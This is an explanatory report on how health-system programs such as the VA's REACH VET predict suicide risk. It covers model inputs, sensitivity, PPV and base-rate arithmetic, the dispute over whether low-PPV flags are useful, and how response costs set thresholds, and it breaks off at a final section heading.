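# Acting on Machine Predictions of Rare Harmful Events: Lessons from Suicide-Risk Prediction

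## How suicide-risk prediction programs work

A suicide-risk prediction program is software that uses information a health system already holds to estimate how likely each patient is to attempt suicide or die by suicide within a set period. Staff then follow up with the patients who have the highest estimates, usually by calling them or asking a clinician to look more closely at the next visit. The best documented program belongs to the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the hospital and clinic network of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and has run nationwide since 2017. Other American health systems have built their own programs, and chatbot companies have more recently begun scanning conversations for users in danger.

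All of these programs try to predict an event that is disastrous and very rare. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, counted an average of 179 suicides a month among 6.3 million VHA patients in 2018. The base rate, which is the share of the monitored population in which the event occurs within a stated period, was therefore fewer than three per 100,000 per month.

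### From questionnaires to health records

Clinicians have long judged suicide risk by talking with the patient, looking for known risk factors and handing out short questionnaires. The most familiar question is item 9 of the Patient Health Questionnaire, a depression form, which asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has had thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Patients who answer "nearly every day" are seven times as likely to attempt suicide in the next 90 days as patients who answer "not at all", according to *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*.

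Yet a third of attempts and deaths in the same health systems came from patients who reported no such thoughts. The share was larger at VHA, where 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on item 9, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. It was also larger in the US Army, which asks soldiers about suicidality at a yearly health assessment. In *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers using information available* (2025), which covers 452,473 soldiers, those who had denied suicidality made 95% of the attempts in the following six months. Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025) list some likely reasons in *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*: people may not believe they are at risk, may feel ambivalent, or may conceal what they feel. Others skip or refuse the form, and clinic staff following the usual routine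 may not ask them anything further.

Questionnaires also flag far too many people. The editorial *Anticipating Suicide Will Be Hard, But This Is Progress* (2018) gives figures for 100,000 outpatients in a large health system. Some 23,000 will report having thought about suicide on at least several days of the past two weeks. In the next 30 days, 103 will attempt suicide and eight will die.

Clinical judgment based on risk factors did not fill the gap. *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*, VHA's description of its program, cites a large meta-analysis in which risk factors predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. McCarthy explains that many characteristics are associated with suicide, but most only weakly. A statistical model can combine dozens of these weak signals in the same way for every patient, without anyone having to ask a question. This requires no new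 discoveries about suicide, since most of the predictors in these models are ones that any mental health clinician would recognize.

### REACH VET, step by step

VHA's program is called REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment). Scientists at VHA and the National Institute of Mental Health started work on it in 2013. Their first model combined 381 items from the electronic health record. McCarthy, Bossarte and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive modeling and concentration of the risk of suicide*, reported that the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores died by suicide at 39 times the average rate in the data used to build the model, and at 30 times the average rate in data held back to test it. A drop like this is normal, because a model always fits some chance patterns in the data used to build it.

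A model with 381 inputs was too cumbersome to run every month, so Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017) cut it to 61 inputs in *Developing practical suicide risk prediction model targeting high risk patients*. They compared the records of all 6,360 VHA patients who died by suicide in fiscal years 2009 to 2011 with those of a 1% sample of living patients. They used a regression that penalizes large coefficients, which removes weak predictors by shrinking their coefficients to zero. The smaller model identified about as many of the suicides as the larger one. More elaborate machine-learning methods performed about as well, and VHA chose the regression. In November 2016 each facility received the names of its eight highest-scoring patients, and by February 2017 each had received the full list.

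In June 2025 VHA switched to REACH VET 2.0, a revised model that adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as predictors and drops race and ethnicity. By the end of that year the program had flagged more than 130,000 veterans, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). A flag here is a program's decision to mark a person, or in some programs a visit, for a response.

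Each month VHA staff run the model on the records of everyone who has received VHA care in the past two years. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, gives the fullest public account of the model's inputs. The 61 inputs of the 2017 model include age, sex and marital status; diagnoses such as depression, bipolar disorder, chronic pain and diabetes; prescriptions for antidepressants, sedatives and statins; and emergency visits, outpatient days and discharges from psychiatric wards. Many of these appear as several inputs covering different periods. For example, there are separate inputs for a suicide attempt in the past month, the past six months and the past 18 months.

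Software multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient, adds the products to a constant, and converts the sum *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Slides from the Veterans Health Administration (2017) list the coefficients. A patient who left a psychiatric ward within the past month falls into four overlapping time windows, with coefficients of 0.608, 0.221, 0.038 and 0.559. These add up to about 1.43, which multiplies the predicted odds of suicide by e^1.43, or roughly 4.2, compared with an otherwise identical patient who had no such stay in two years. A suicide attempt in the past month multiplies the odds by about 3, so a patient with both has nearly 13 times the odds.

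The fitting method picks a small set of inputs that predict well together, so individual coefficients can look odd and don't show what causes suicide. For example, a statin prescription slightly lowers the score. Recorded homelessness does too, although almost half of the veterans flagged in October 2020 had experienced homelessness in the previous two years. Presumably the other inputs already capture most of what homelessness indicates.

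VHA's program ranks the patients at each of about 140 facilities by predicted risk and flags the top 0.1%, or roughly 6,600 people a month nationally. At the seven facilities GAO examined, the June 2021 lists had between 16 and 46 names. Because each facility's patients are ranked separately, a patient flagged at one facility might not be flagged at another where more patients are severely ill.

Most veterans on a given list have been flagged before. Repeat identifications made up 72% of the 351,234 that GAO counted between February 2017 and June 2021, and more than 1,400 veterans were identified over 20 times. Clinicians had not previously marked about three quarters of flagged veterans as high-risk in their records, which suggests that the model adds something to clinical judgment. But officials at all seven facilities said they already knew most of the flagged veterans, because those veterans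 were already in care. One official thought the program was most useful for other patients, such as someone with a new cancer diagnosis who is in and out of the hospital but has no contact with mental health staff.

Every facility has a REACH VET coordinator, who opens the list on an internal dashboard. For each new name, the coordinator has a week to choose a clinician, notify them and record this in the patient's file. The coordinator assigns patients already in mental health treatment to their mental health clinician, and the rest to primary care or mental health staff.

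The clinician has the following week to review the patient's record for gaps, such as a missed appointment nobody followed up, an outdated diagnosis or a treatment the patient needs but has not received. Then the clinician contacts the veteran. VHA recommends telling patients about the flag unless there is a clinical reason not to. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, Matthew Miller, VA's executive director of suicide prevention, describes an unscripted call in which the clinician mentions the elevated risk, offers resources and asks what the veteran thinks would help. If the veteran is flagged again the next month, the clinician decides whether to call again.

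The clinician may offer a safety plan, which is a prioritized list of coping strategies that the veteran and a member of the care team write together. The clinician may also send regular caring messages or pay closer attention to stressful events in the veteran's life. VHA recommends these measures but doesn't require them. Its planners had little evidence about what helps people identified as at risk by a statistical model, some of whom have never reported a suicidal thought.

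### Two civilian designs

The Mental Health Research Network, a group of research centers inside large health systems, built models that score visits rather than people. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes how the models were developed using about 20 million visits by 3 million patients aged 13 or older, in seven systems that include several regions of Kaiser Permanente. Each visit was either to a mental health clinic or to primary care with a mental health diagnosis. The researchers started with 313 candidate predictors from up to five years of records, including past answers to item 9 where available, and predicted suicide attempts and deaths in the 90 days after each visit. They fitted the models on 65% of the visits and tested them on the other 35%. In the clinics where Stumbo and colleagues are running a trial, a flag prompts the clinician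 to do a structured risk assessment even if the patient skipped the questionnaire or denied suicidal thoughts. The next steps depend on the assessment and the clinician's judgment.

When a patient checks in, Vanderbilt University Medical Center's model estimates the probability that they will attempt suicide within 30 days. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. Its inputs are diagnoses, medications, demographics, five years of hospital use and a measure of deprivation in the patient's zip code. It doesn't need a questionnaire, so it can run in clinics that don't ask patients about suicide. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues first recorded 115,905 predictions without showing any to clinicians (*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, 2021). Walsh, Ripperger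 and colleagues later studied the model's use in neurology clinics (*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, 2025). In these clinics, a predicted risk of 2% or more, which occurred at about 8% of visits, triggered either a pop-up or an unobtrusive icon on the clinician's screen, suggesting an in-person assessment.

### How to measure accuracy

The usual measures of accuracy all come from sorting cases into four groups. The table below applies the Mental Health Research Network's published rates to 100,000 mental health visits. The model flags roughly the 5% of visits with the highest risk scores for a suicide attempt within 90 days.

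| | Attempt within 90 days | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 271 | 4,770 | 5,041 |
| Not flagged | 349 | 94,610 | 94,959 |
| Total | 620 | 99,380 | 100,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true events that the program flagged beforehand, 271 of 620, or 43.7%. The other 349 are missed cases. *Specificity* is the share of non-events that it did not flag, 94,610 of 99,380, or 95.2%. The remaining 4.8% is the false-positive rate. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flags that were followed by the event, 271 of 5,041, or 5.4%. The *likelihood ratio* is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Here, a flag multiplies the odds of an attempt by about nine.

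These figures depend on the *threshold*, the score or rank above which the program flags a case. If the clinics flagged only the top 1% of visits, PPV would rise to 10.4% but sensitivity would fall to 16.8%. If they flagged the top quarter, they would catch 79% of the attempts, but only one flag in 50 would be correct.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event actually happens. If a model assigns a 1% risk to each of 1,000 patients, about ten of them should go on to have the event. The Network's model predicted a 13.0% risk of an attempt for the top 0.5% of mental health visits, close to the observed rate of 12.7%. Vanderbilt's model was poorly calibrated at first because its developers had trained it on 3,250 people with verified attempts and 12,695 without, so about one training record in five belonged to someone who had attempted suicide. In live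 use, Walsh and colleagues recorded only 129 attempts across the 115,905 predictions. After they refitted the probabilities on the first five months of live data, calibration improved over the next five. Such errors matter a great deal for a program that acts at a fixed 2% risk, but much less for REACH VET, which selects patients by rank, because inflating everyone's risk by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

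The *area under the curve* (AUC) summarizes a model's performance over all possible thresholds rather than at just one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen visit that preceded an attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen visit that did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Network's model reached 0.851 for attempts after mental health visits, and the Army's records-based model reached 0.794.

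A model's AUC can fall sharply in a different population, though. Vanderbilt's model had an AUC of 0.797 across the whole medical center but 0.544 in its psychiatric settings, where many patients share the risk factors that set people apart in a general hospital. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* reports that the model's AUC was 0.645 among emergency patients who already had suicidal thoughts, and 0.547 on a second data set. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that most flags are correct. For suicide deaths after mental health visits, the Network's AUC was 0.861, slightly better than for attempts, but the PPV at the same 5% threshold was 0.26%.

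### From score to outcome

A score can prevent a suicide only if the patient is in the data and the model ranks them high enough to be flagged. About three in five veterans who died by suicide in 2019 had received no VHA care that year or the year before, so REACH VET could not have scored them. Among VHA patients, Harris and colleagues found that the flagged 0.1% account for only about 2% of suicides in the following month.

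Coordinators and clinicians then act on the lists. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) tracked this work in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*. In March 2017 coordinators acknowledged 87% of the flagged names, but clinicians reviewed the care of only 46% and tried to contact 43%. They reached 2,024 of 6,334 veterans, about a third. By December 2018 the share reached had risen to 61%, and McCarthy's figures for September 2021 imply about 88%. By October 2020 clinicians had tried to contact 98% of flagged veterans, which VHA's *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program* overstates by saying they "contacted" 98%. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue veterans who did not respond.

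A veteran who answers the phone may still decline the care a clinician offers, or the clinician may offer little. Among flagged veterans with no safety plan in the previous two years, about 17% had a new one within six months. The care also has to work. McCarthy and colleagues found fewer documented suicide attempts among veterans in the program, but no detectable difference in deaths by suicide.

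## Why most flags are false when the event is rare

The Mental Health Research Network's flags for suicide attempts are correct about 20 times as often as its flags for suicide deaths, because deaths are much rarer. About one mental health visit in 160 precedes an attempt within 90 days, and roughly one in 4,000 precedes a death. The model for deaths tells patients apart at least as well as the model for attempts. Its flags multiply the odds of the event by 11, according to *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), compared with about nine for attempts.

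### From base rate to PPV

Suppose a program monitors N people and the base rate is p. Then pN people will have the event and (1 − p)N will not. If the program's sensitivity is S and its false-positive rate is F, it correctly flags S × pN people and wrongly flags F × (1 − p)N. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives the odds that a flagged person will have the event:

correct flags / wrong flags = p/(1 − p) × S/F

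The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of the event before the program scores anyone, and S/F is the likelihood ratio. The odds after a flag are the product of the two, which is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The PPV is the odds after a flag divided by one plus those odds.

For attempts after mental health visits, the odds before a flag are 620 to 99,380, or about 1 to 160. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 9.1 gives odds of about 1 to 17.6, or a PPV of 5.4%.

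When an event is very rare, its odds and probability are almost equal, so the odds that a flag is correct are roughly the base rate times the likelihood ratio. In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate the likelihood ratios needed when an event happens to 1% of people. A PPV of 10% requires a likelihood ratio of 11, a PPV of 25% requires 33, and a PPV of 50% requires 99. They say that researchers in many fields of epidemiology rarely observe likelihood ratios large enough for a high PPV. In an average month, about one VHA patient in 35,000 dies by suicide, so half the flags would be correct only if the likelihood ratio were about 35,000.

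### REACH VET's accuracy in 2018

Veterans Health Administration slides from 2017 give a 33-fold suicide rate for the top 0.1% over the first month. A clinician can't tell from a relative rate alone how likely a flagged patient is to die by suicide. Harris and colleagues point out that the developers had not reported this probability, the PPV, and they set out to calculate it.

They applied the 2017 coefficients to the records of every VHA patient alive at the start of March, May, July, September and November 2018. They flagged the 0.1% with the highest scores and used cause-of-death data to identify who died by suicide in the next 30 days. The same kind of table as before shows the averages for the five months.

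| Average month, 2018 | Suicide within 30 days | No suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3.4 | 6,273 | 6,276 |
| Not flagged | 175.6 | 6,270,657 | 6,270,833 |
| Total | 179 | 6,276,930 | 6,277,109 |

Sensitivity is 3.4 out of 179, or 1.9%. The false-positive rate is 6,273 out of 6,276,930, or 0.1%. Dividing sensitivity by the false-positive rate gives a likelihood ratio of 19. The odds of suicide before a flag are 1 to about 35,000. Multiplying them by 19 gives odds of 1 to about 1,850, so the PPV is 0.054%. VHA flagged about 1,850 patients for every one who died by suicide in the following month, and 98% of the deaths were among patients it had not flagged.

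These estimates are based on only about 17 deaths among flagged patients over the five months. The 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from 0.034% to 0.087%, or from about one flag in 2,900 to one in 1,150. Harris and colleagues reconstructed the 2018 scores because the originals were not available, and they appear to have ranked all patients together, while the program ranks them within each facility. The program was already running in 2018 and may have prevented some deaths among the people it flagged, though Harris and colleagues think this had little effect on the results. These problems are unlikely to change the conclusion that most flags are false. Even at the top of the confidence interval, more than 99.9% of flags were not followed by a suicide that month.

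No model could achieve a PPV above 2.9% with a list this long. Even if a model ranked all 179 people who were about to die at the top, VHA would still flag 6,276 patients, about 35 for each death, and 6,097 of those flags would be wrong.

But REACH VET's PPV is far below this ceiling. A perfect model would have flagged 179 of the people who died, while the real one flagged three or four. The PPV can't exceed 2.9% because suicide is rare and the list is long. It falls further, to 0.054%, because the model has limited ability to identify who will die.

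Flagging more patients finds more of the suicides, but the share found grows more slowly than the list. According to VHA's slides, a tier's share of suicides equals its share of patients times its suicide rate relative to the average. In the slides' data, the top 1% of patients had 9.5 times the average suicide rate over one month, so they accounted for 9.5% of the suicides. The top 5% had 4.1 times the average rate and accounted for about 21%. If VHA flagged the top 5%, nearly 300,000 veterans, it would still miss about four in five suicides, and the average veteran flagged would have about an eighth of the risk of someone in the top 0.1%.

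The PPV also depends on the follow-up period, so a PPV quoted without one means very little. According to the same slides, the top 0.1% had 14.5 times the average suicide rate over 12 months. The average rate in 2018 was 34.2 per 100,000 a year, so about 0.5% of flagged patients, or one in 200, would die by suicide within a year. That is nine times the PPV for one month, even though the relative rate is less than half as high. The flagged patients are the same, but the longer period gives more time for a death to occur. A death eleven months after a flag is weak evidence that the clinician needed to call that week.

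### Deaths or attempts

The results look much better when Harris and colleagues repeat the analysis with a broader outcome, counting anyone who attempted suicide or died by suicide in the 30 days.

| | Suicide deaths | Attempts or deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the event per month | 179 | 2,236 |
| Of these, flagged | 3.4 | 325 |
| Likelihood ratio | 19 | 153 |
| PPV | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Best possible PPV | 2.9% | 36% |
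| Missed cases | 98.1% | 85.5% |

One flag in 19 is now correct, instead of one in 1,850. The broader outcome is about 12 times as common as death alone, which would raise the PPV about twelvefold if nothing else changed. The remaining factor of eight comes from a higher likelihood ratio. The model is far better at identifying people who will attempt suicide than people who will die, even though VHA built it to predict deaths.

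There are two plausible reasons. First, many of the inputs, such as earlier attempts and recent psychiatric stays, describe people who are likely to make another attempt. Second, an attempt counts only if it appears in VHA's records, as a diagnosis code or a staff report, and staff are more likely to hear about an attempt by a patient they see often. The model gives high scores to many such patients, so some of its apparent skill may be in predicting whose attempts get recorded. The death data don't have this problem, because they include people VHA staff had lost touch with. McCarthy notes that reports from VA sites identify only about one in three suicides among VHA patients, and staff probably don't hear about attempts much more reliably.

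Another model built for veterans shows a similar gap. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* reports an AUC of 0.73 for suicide over two years and 0.83 for a combined outcome.

REACH VET's list of 6,276 names fails almost completely as a way of finding the people who will die by suicide next month. It does fairly well at finding patients in serious trouble, since people on the list are about 145 times as likely as the average patient to attempt suicide or die by suicide within the month. That higher risk is a good reason to look at these patients' care, but it is weak evidence that the program will prevent deaths. Attempts far outnumber deaths, so a model could find many of the patients who will attempt suicide and hardly any of those who will die.

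Fanshawe and Fazel also discuss this choice of outcome. Predicting self-harm or suicidal thoughts gives researchers far more cases, and self-harm is a serious harm in its own right. But clinicians may not change what they do if they don't consider the predicted outcome meaningful, and most patients with suicidal thoughts never die by suicide.

### Better models

*Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide risk*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the work behind REACH VET 2.0, says that the new model uses 650 predictors, more than ten times as many as the old one. Its developers used data from more than 7 million veterans observed between 2016 and 2019, and ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models. The summary reports "improved case identification" and "greater risk concentration" but gives no sensitivity or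 PPV. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that Evan Carey, acting director of VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, told lawmakers in September 2025 that the update would ensure "ongoing high performance". He also gave no figure for the improvement.

The arithmetic limits what the new model can achieve while VHA flags 0.1% of patients. If version 2.0 found twice the share of suicides that Harris and colleagues measured for the old model, it would find about seven a month. About one flag in 920 would be correct, a PPV of 0.11%, and the model would miss 96% of the suicides. Even if it found ten times as many as the old model, more than 99% of its flags would be wrong and it would miss about four suicides in five.

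There are reasons to doubt that more data and cleverer methods will produce an advance of that size. Fanshawe and Fazel expect machine learning to bring "at best an incremental improvement". Rarity makes a model hard to build as well as hard to use, which is the "double whammy" in their paper's title. If 1% of people without some risk factor have the event, and the factor doubles the risk, researchers need more than 5,000 people to detect this one factor's effect reliably when half the population has it, and more than 14,000 when only a tenth does. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events for each factor examined, but Fanshawe and Fazel mention one study that examined 272 risk factors with data on 33 suicides. A very large health system can have enough data, but its records mostly lack the day-to-day changes in mood and behavior that might show when someone is in danger.

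Published results fit that expectation. The best known early assessment is a 2019 systematic review of suicide prediction models by Belsher and colleagues. It found that the models classify people accurately overall but that "their accuracy of predicting a future event is near 0" (quoted in Fanshawe and Fazel). Both findings can be true because overall accuracy is a nearly worthless measure when events are rare. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 99.997% of VHA patients correctly each month, slightly more than REACH VET does.

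Spittal and colleagues did a newer and larger review. They searched eight databases up to April 2025 for machine-learning models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, and found 53 studies with enough detail to analyze, covering 35 million records. Where a study reported several thresholds, they used the one that flags the top 5% by predicted risk.

Their most useful figures come from cohort studies, in which researchers score a whole group of patients and see who goes on to have the event. For suicide, the pooled sensitivity was 45%, the specificity 95% and the likelihood ratio 9.9. For self-harm, the figures were 46%, 95% and 9.4. The likelihood ratio for suicide is uncertain, with a plausible range of 3.8 to 21.9. REACH VET's likelihood ratio of 19 is higher only because VHA flags so few people. At the top 5%, the figures in VHA's slides imply a likelihood ratio of about 4.

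Spittal and colleagues calculated the PPVs such models would have in practice for a range of likelihood ratios and one-year base rates. The table gives some of their results.

| Event within a year | Base rate | PPV if likelihood ratio is 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| Suicide after a psychiatric hospital stay | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 20.1% |
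| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 9.3% | 16.9% | 29.0% | 50.5% |
| Self-harm after a psychiatric hospital stay | 6.5% | 25.8% | 41.0% | 58.2% | 77.7% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 48.8% | 65.6% | 79.2% | 90.5% |

In the table, moving down to a higher-risk group raises the PPV much more than moving across to a better model. With a likelihood ratio of 10, about what current models achieve, the PPV is 0.1% for suicide in the general population and 66% for repeat self-harm among people a hospital has just treated for self-harm. But the bottom rows are less encouraging than they look, because a clinician discharging a patient usually cares about the next few days or weeks. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after a psychiatric stay, but only 2.1% in the first four weeks. Over those four weeks, even a likelihood ratio of 20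 would give a PPV of only 30%.

The review also reports a headline PPV of 6% for suicide, calculated with a base rate of 0.7%, the average across the cohort studies. Those studies cover groups ranging from the general population to people in Iran who had already attempted suicide, 8.4% of whom later died by suicide. In most places where a health system would run such a model, the base rate is far lower than 0.7%, so the PPV is far lower than 6%.

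### How case-control studies flatter a model

Some published models appear to do far better, with PPVs of 80% or 90%. Many of these figures come from case-control studies, which made up 17 of the 53. In a case-control study, researchers test how well a model separates people who had the event from a comparison group who did not. The researchers set the base rate themselves by choosing the size of each group. Often they make the groups equal, which gives a base rate of 50%, far higher than the rate of suicide attempts among actual patients.

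Spittal and colleagues' data include a 2017 study by Walsh in which 63% of the patients had attempted suicide. The model's PPV was 80%, but its likelihood ratio was only 2.3. The odds that a patient had attempted suicide were 1.7 to 1 before the model scored anyone, and a flag raised them to about 4 to 1. If 2.1% of patients had harmed themselves, the average in the cohort studies of self-harm, the same model would have had a PPV of about 5%.

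Spittal and colleagues correct PPV for an artificial base rate, which is easy, but correcting for an artificial comparison group is harder. Sensitivity doesn't depend directly on the base rate, yet pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in case-control studies and 46% in cohort studies, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.80. Models probably did better in case-control studies because many of those studies gave them an easier task. One Turkish study in the review, for example, compared people who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy people. A clinic needs a model that can distinguish the few depressed patients who will attempt suicide from the many who won't.

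This advantage doesn't extend to the likelihood ratio, which was 9.2 in the case-control studies and 9.4 in the cohort studies. The case-control models found more of the true cases but also wrongly flagged more people, and the two effects canceled out. At the same base rate, flags from the two groups of models would be about equally likely to be correct.

Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. They rated 26 at high risk and could not tell for the other 24.

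### Does a low PPV make a model useless?

Spittal and colleagues argue against using the models for the two purposes that developers usually have in mind. The first is screening, in which a flag leads to a fuller assessment. They compared the models with 12 standard criteria for a worthwhile screening program. The models met one, an adequate understanding of how the problem is distributed in the population, and partly met another, agreement about what to do after a positive result. The second purpose is allocating intensive treatment. They argue that most of it would go to people who didn't need it, while most of the people who went on to harm themselves would be left out. They add that a low score can falsely reassure clinicians, and that work on risk scores distracts hospitals from basic tasks such as seeing patients promptly.

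They would prefer clinicians to offer every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm a needs assessment, treatment for risk factors that can be changed, and effective aftercare. Several kinds of therapy and follow-up reduce repeat self-harm without anyone first sorting patients by risk.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) answered an earlier round of these criticisms in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, arguing that critics are using the wrong measures. Fazel, a psychiatrist at Oxford, has a stake in this debate because his group developed OxSATS, a calculator that estimates the 12-month risk of suicide after self-harm.

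Sorting patients into "high risk" and "low risk" can lead people to count every high-risk patient who survives as an error. OxSATS instead gives each patient a probability, much as doctors estimate a patient's chance of heart disease over ten years. If a calibrated model gives a patient a 3% risk, the patient's survival doesn't make the estimate wrong. On this view, evaluators should first check calibration and the AUC, neither of which depends on a threshold.

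This is a fair point about models, but it is less useful to programs. VHA has to decide whom to call, and a coordinator either calls a patient or doesn't. Once a program acts on some people and not others, it has a threshold, and the PPV is the share of people above that threshold who go on to have the predicted outcome.

In their better argument, Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept the threshold and consider the consequences of the response. Any model will have a low PPV for an event as rare as suicide, so a low PPV alone can't be enough to reject a model. If the response does little harm and has other benefits, a great many false flags may be acceptable. They cite a simulation for US primary care in which phone calls and safety planning were worth their cost at a PPV below 1%.

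REACH VET flags about 1,850 patients for each one who dies by suicide in the following month. If outreach prevented one in ten of those suicides, VHA would have to flag about 18,500 patients to prevent one. That might be worthwhile if each flag led to a chart review and a phone call, but it would be indefensible if each led to a stay in a locked ward.

VHA's data also give some support to the argument about other benefits. In the month after scoring, patients in the top 0.1% died from accidents and other external causes apart from suicide at nine times the average rate, and they spent 113 times the average number of days in mental health beds. When VHA reviewed the charts of such patients, it found possible gaps in their care, including too little use of effective psychotherapy, and 27% were on four or more medications. A clinician who fixes one of these problems helps the patient, even if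 the patient would never have attempted suicide.

Rarity makes a low PPV unavoidable, but it doesn't force a model to miss 98% of deaths when the list is long enough to include them all. Spittal and colleagues make a similar argument against the cost-effectiveness studies. A program can be worth its cost and still leave out most of the people who would have benefited.

How much that matters depends on what the people left out would otherwise have received. Spittal and colleagues write mainly about patients who come to hospital after self-harm. A hospital has few enough of these patients to assess them all, so if it uses a score to decide who gets an assessment, some patients lose care they should have had. VHA can't offer a full assessment to 6.3 million people every month. Veterans who aren't on the REACH VET list continue to receive ordinary care, including VHA's other suicide prevention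 services, so the main danger is that a clinician is reassured by the absence of a flag.

The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fanshawe and Fazel agree that clinicians should not allocate treatment by prediction rules alone, but they think a score can supplement a clinical assessment. Learning that a patient's risk is 5 to 10%, when the average is 1%, might prompt a clinician to write a safety plan or look for treatable risk factors. This is reasonable for the high-risk groups Fanshawe and Fazel have in mind, but harder to apply to REACH VET, where a flag raises the estimated monthly risk of suicide from about 0.003% to 0.054%. Few clinicians would change a patient's treatment because of a probability that small, so the 5.2% risk of an attempt or death is probably more useful to them.

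Accuracy figures alone don't show whether flagging patients does any good. Seyedsalehi and Fazel say finding out requires prospective studies of what happens to patients when clinicians use a model, ideally trials that randomize whole clinics. In March 2024 they knew of no such study for any suicide prediction model.

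## Choosing a threshold and getting people to respond to alerts

How accurate a flag has to be depends on the response it triggers. A response is worth making when its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the patient's untreated risk, the probability of the event if nobody acts on the prediction. Most flagged patients already receive some care, so in practice p is their risk under usual care. The response prevents a share r of the events that would otherwise happen. L is the loss from one event, and C is the combined expense and harm of responding to one patient, including staff time, the patient's time, and any distress or loss of liberty. L and C must be in the same unit, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how much expense and harm is acceptable to prevent one event.

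Dividing both sides by rL gives a break-even risk of C/(rL). A program should respond to patients whose risk is above this and leave the rest to ordinary care. Some doctors may find it easier to say how many patients they would treat to prevent one event. If that number is N, Sinclair, Cook and colleagues show that the break-even risk is 1/(Nr). For example, a doctor who would phone 1,000 patients to prevent one suicide attempt, using calls that prevent 17% of attempts, should phone anyone with a risk above about 0.6%.

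Most suicide-risk programs use a flag to prompt a chart review, a conversation or a structured assessment rather than immediate treatment. These steps are like the tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which describes a physician who withholds treatment when a disease is unlikely, treats without further tests when it is very likely, and tests in between. They cost much less than treatment, so they make sense at a lower risk.

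### What PPV does a response need?

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues gave figures for these quantities in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), the simulation that Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite. They simulated US adults who have a primary care physician and compared two responses to a flagged patient, both of which start with a short extra appointment that costs $76. The first adds a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 and reduce suicide attempts by 17%. The second adds about 12 sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy, which cost $1,088 and reduce attempts by 53%. They counted a response as worthwhile if it cost at most $150,000 for each extra year of life in good health.

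| Needed at 95% specificity | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| PPV for suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV for suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity | 17% | 36% |

The PPVs are for events within a year. The two rows of PPVs describe the same threshold, because about one in 11 attempts in the simulation is fatal.

The simple rule reproduces these results well. For both responses, the results imply an average loss of about $130,000 per attempt, counting fatal and nonfatal attempts together. CBT prevents nearly three times as many attempts as the calls but costs six times as much per flagged patient, so it needs about twice the PPV.

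Assuming the same loss per attempt, coercion needs a far more accurate flag. Suppose a response costs $20,000 in money and harm to the patient, as a stay in a locked ward easily might. If it prevented half of all attempts, the break-even risk would be 31%. If it prevented every attempt, the break-even risk would still be 15%, about 20 times the PPV needed for a safety plan and calls. REACH VET's PPV for attempts or deaths within a month is 5.2%. Some responses also injure people, which raises C further.

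Ross and colleagues point out that doctors in other areas of medicine act on risks about as low as a PPV of 1% or 2%. US guidelines, for example, recommend offering blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their annual risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%.

The simulation's weakest assumption is that the calls prevent 17% of suicide attempts. That figure comes from nine trials in people who had come to an emergency department after an attempt, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 29%. At the time, nobody had tested these responses in outpatients flagged by a model. If the calls prevented half as many attempts, the required PPV would double to 1.6%, and if they prevented none, no PPV would be high enough. Ross and colleagues also left out the costs of training staff and building alerts into medical records, and any stigma from being labeled high-risk. They concluded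 that several models were accurate enough for pilot projects, but that using their results to justify a large program would be premature.

By contrast, halving or doubling the population's suicide risk barely changed the required PPV, although a lower base rate makes any given PPV harder to reach.

### Flagging by risk or by capacity

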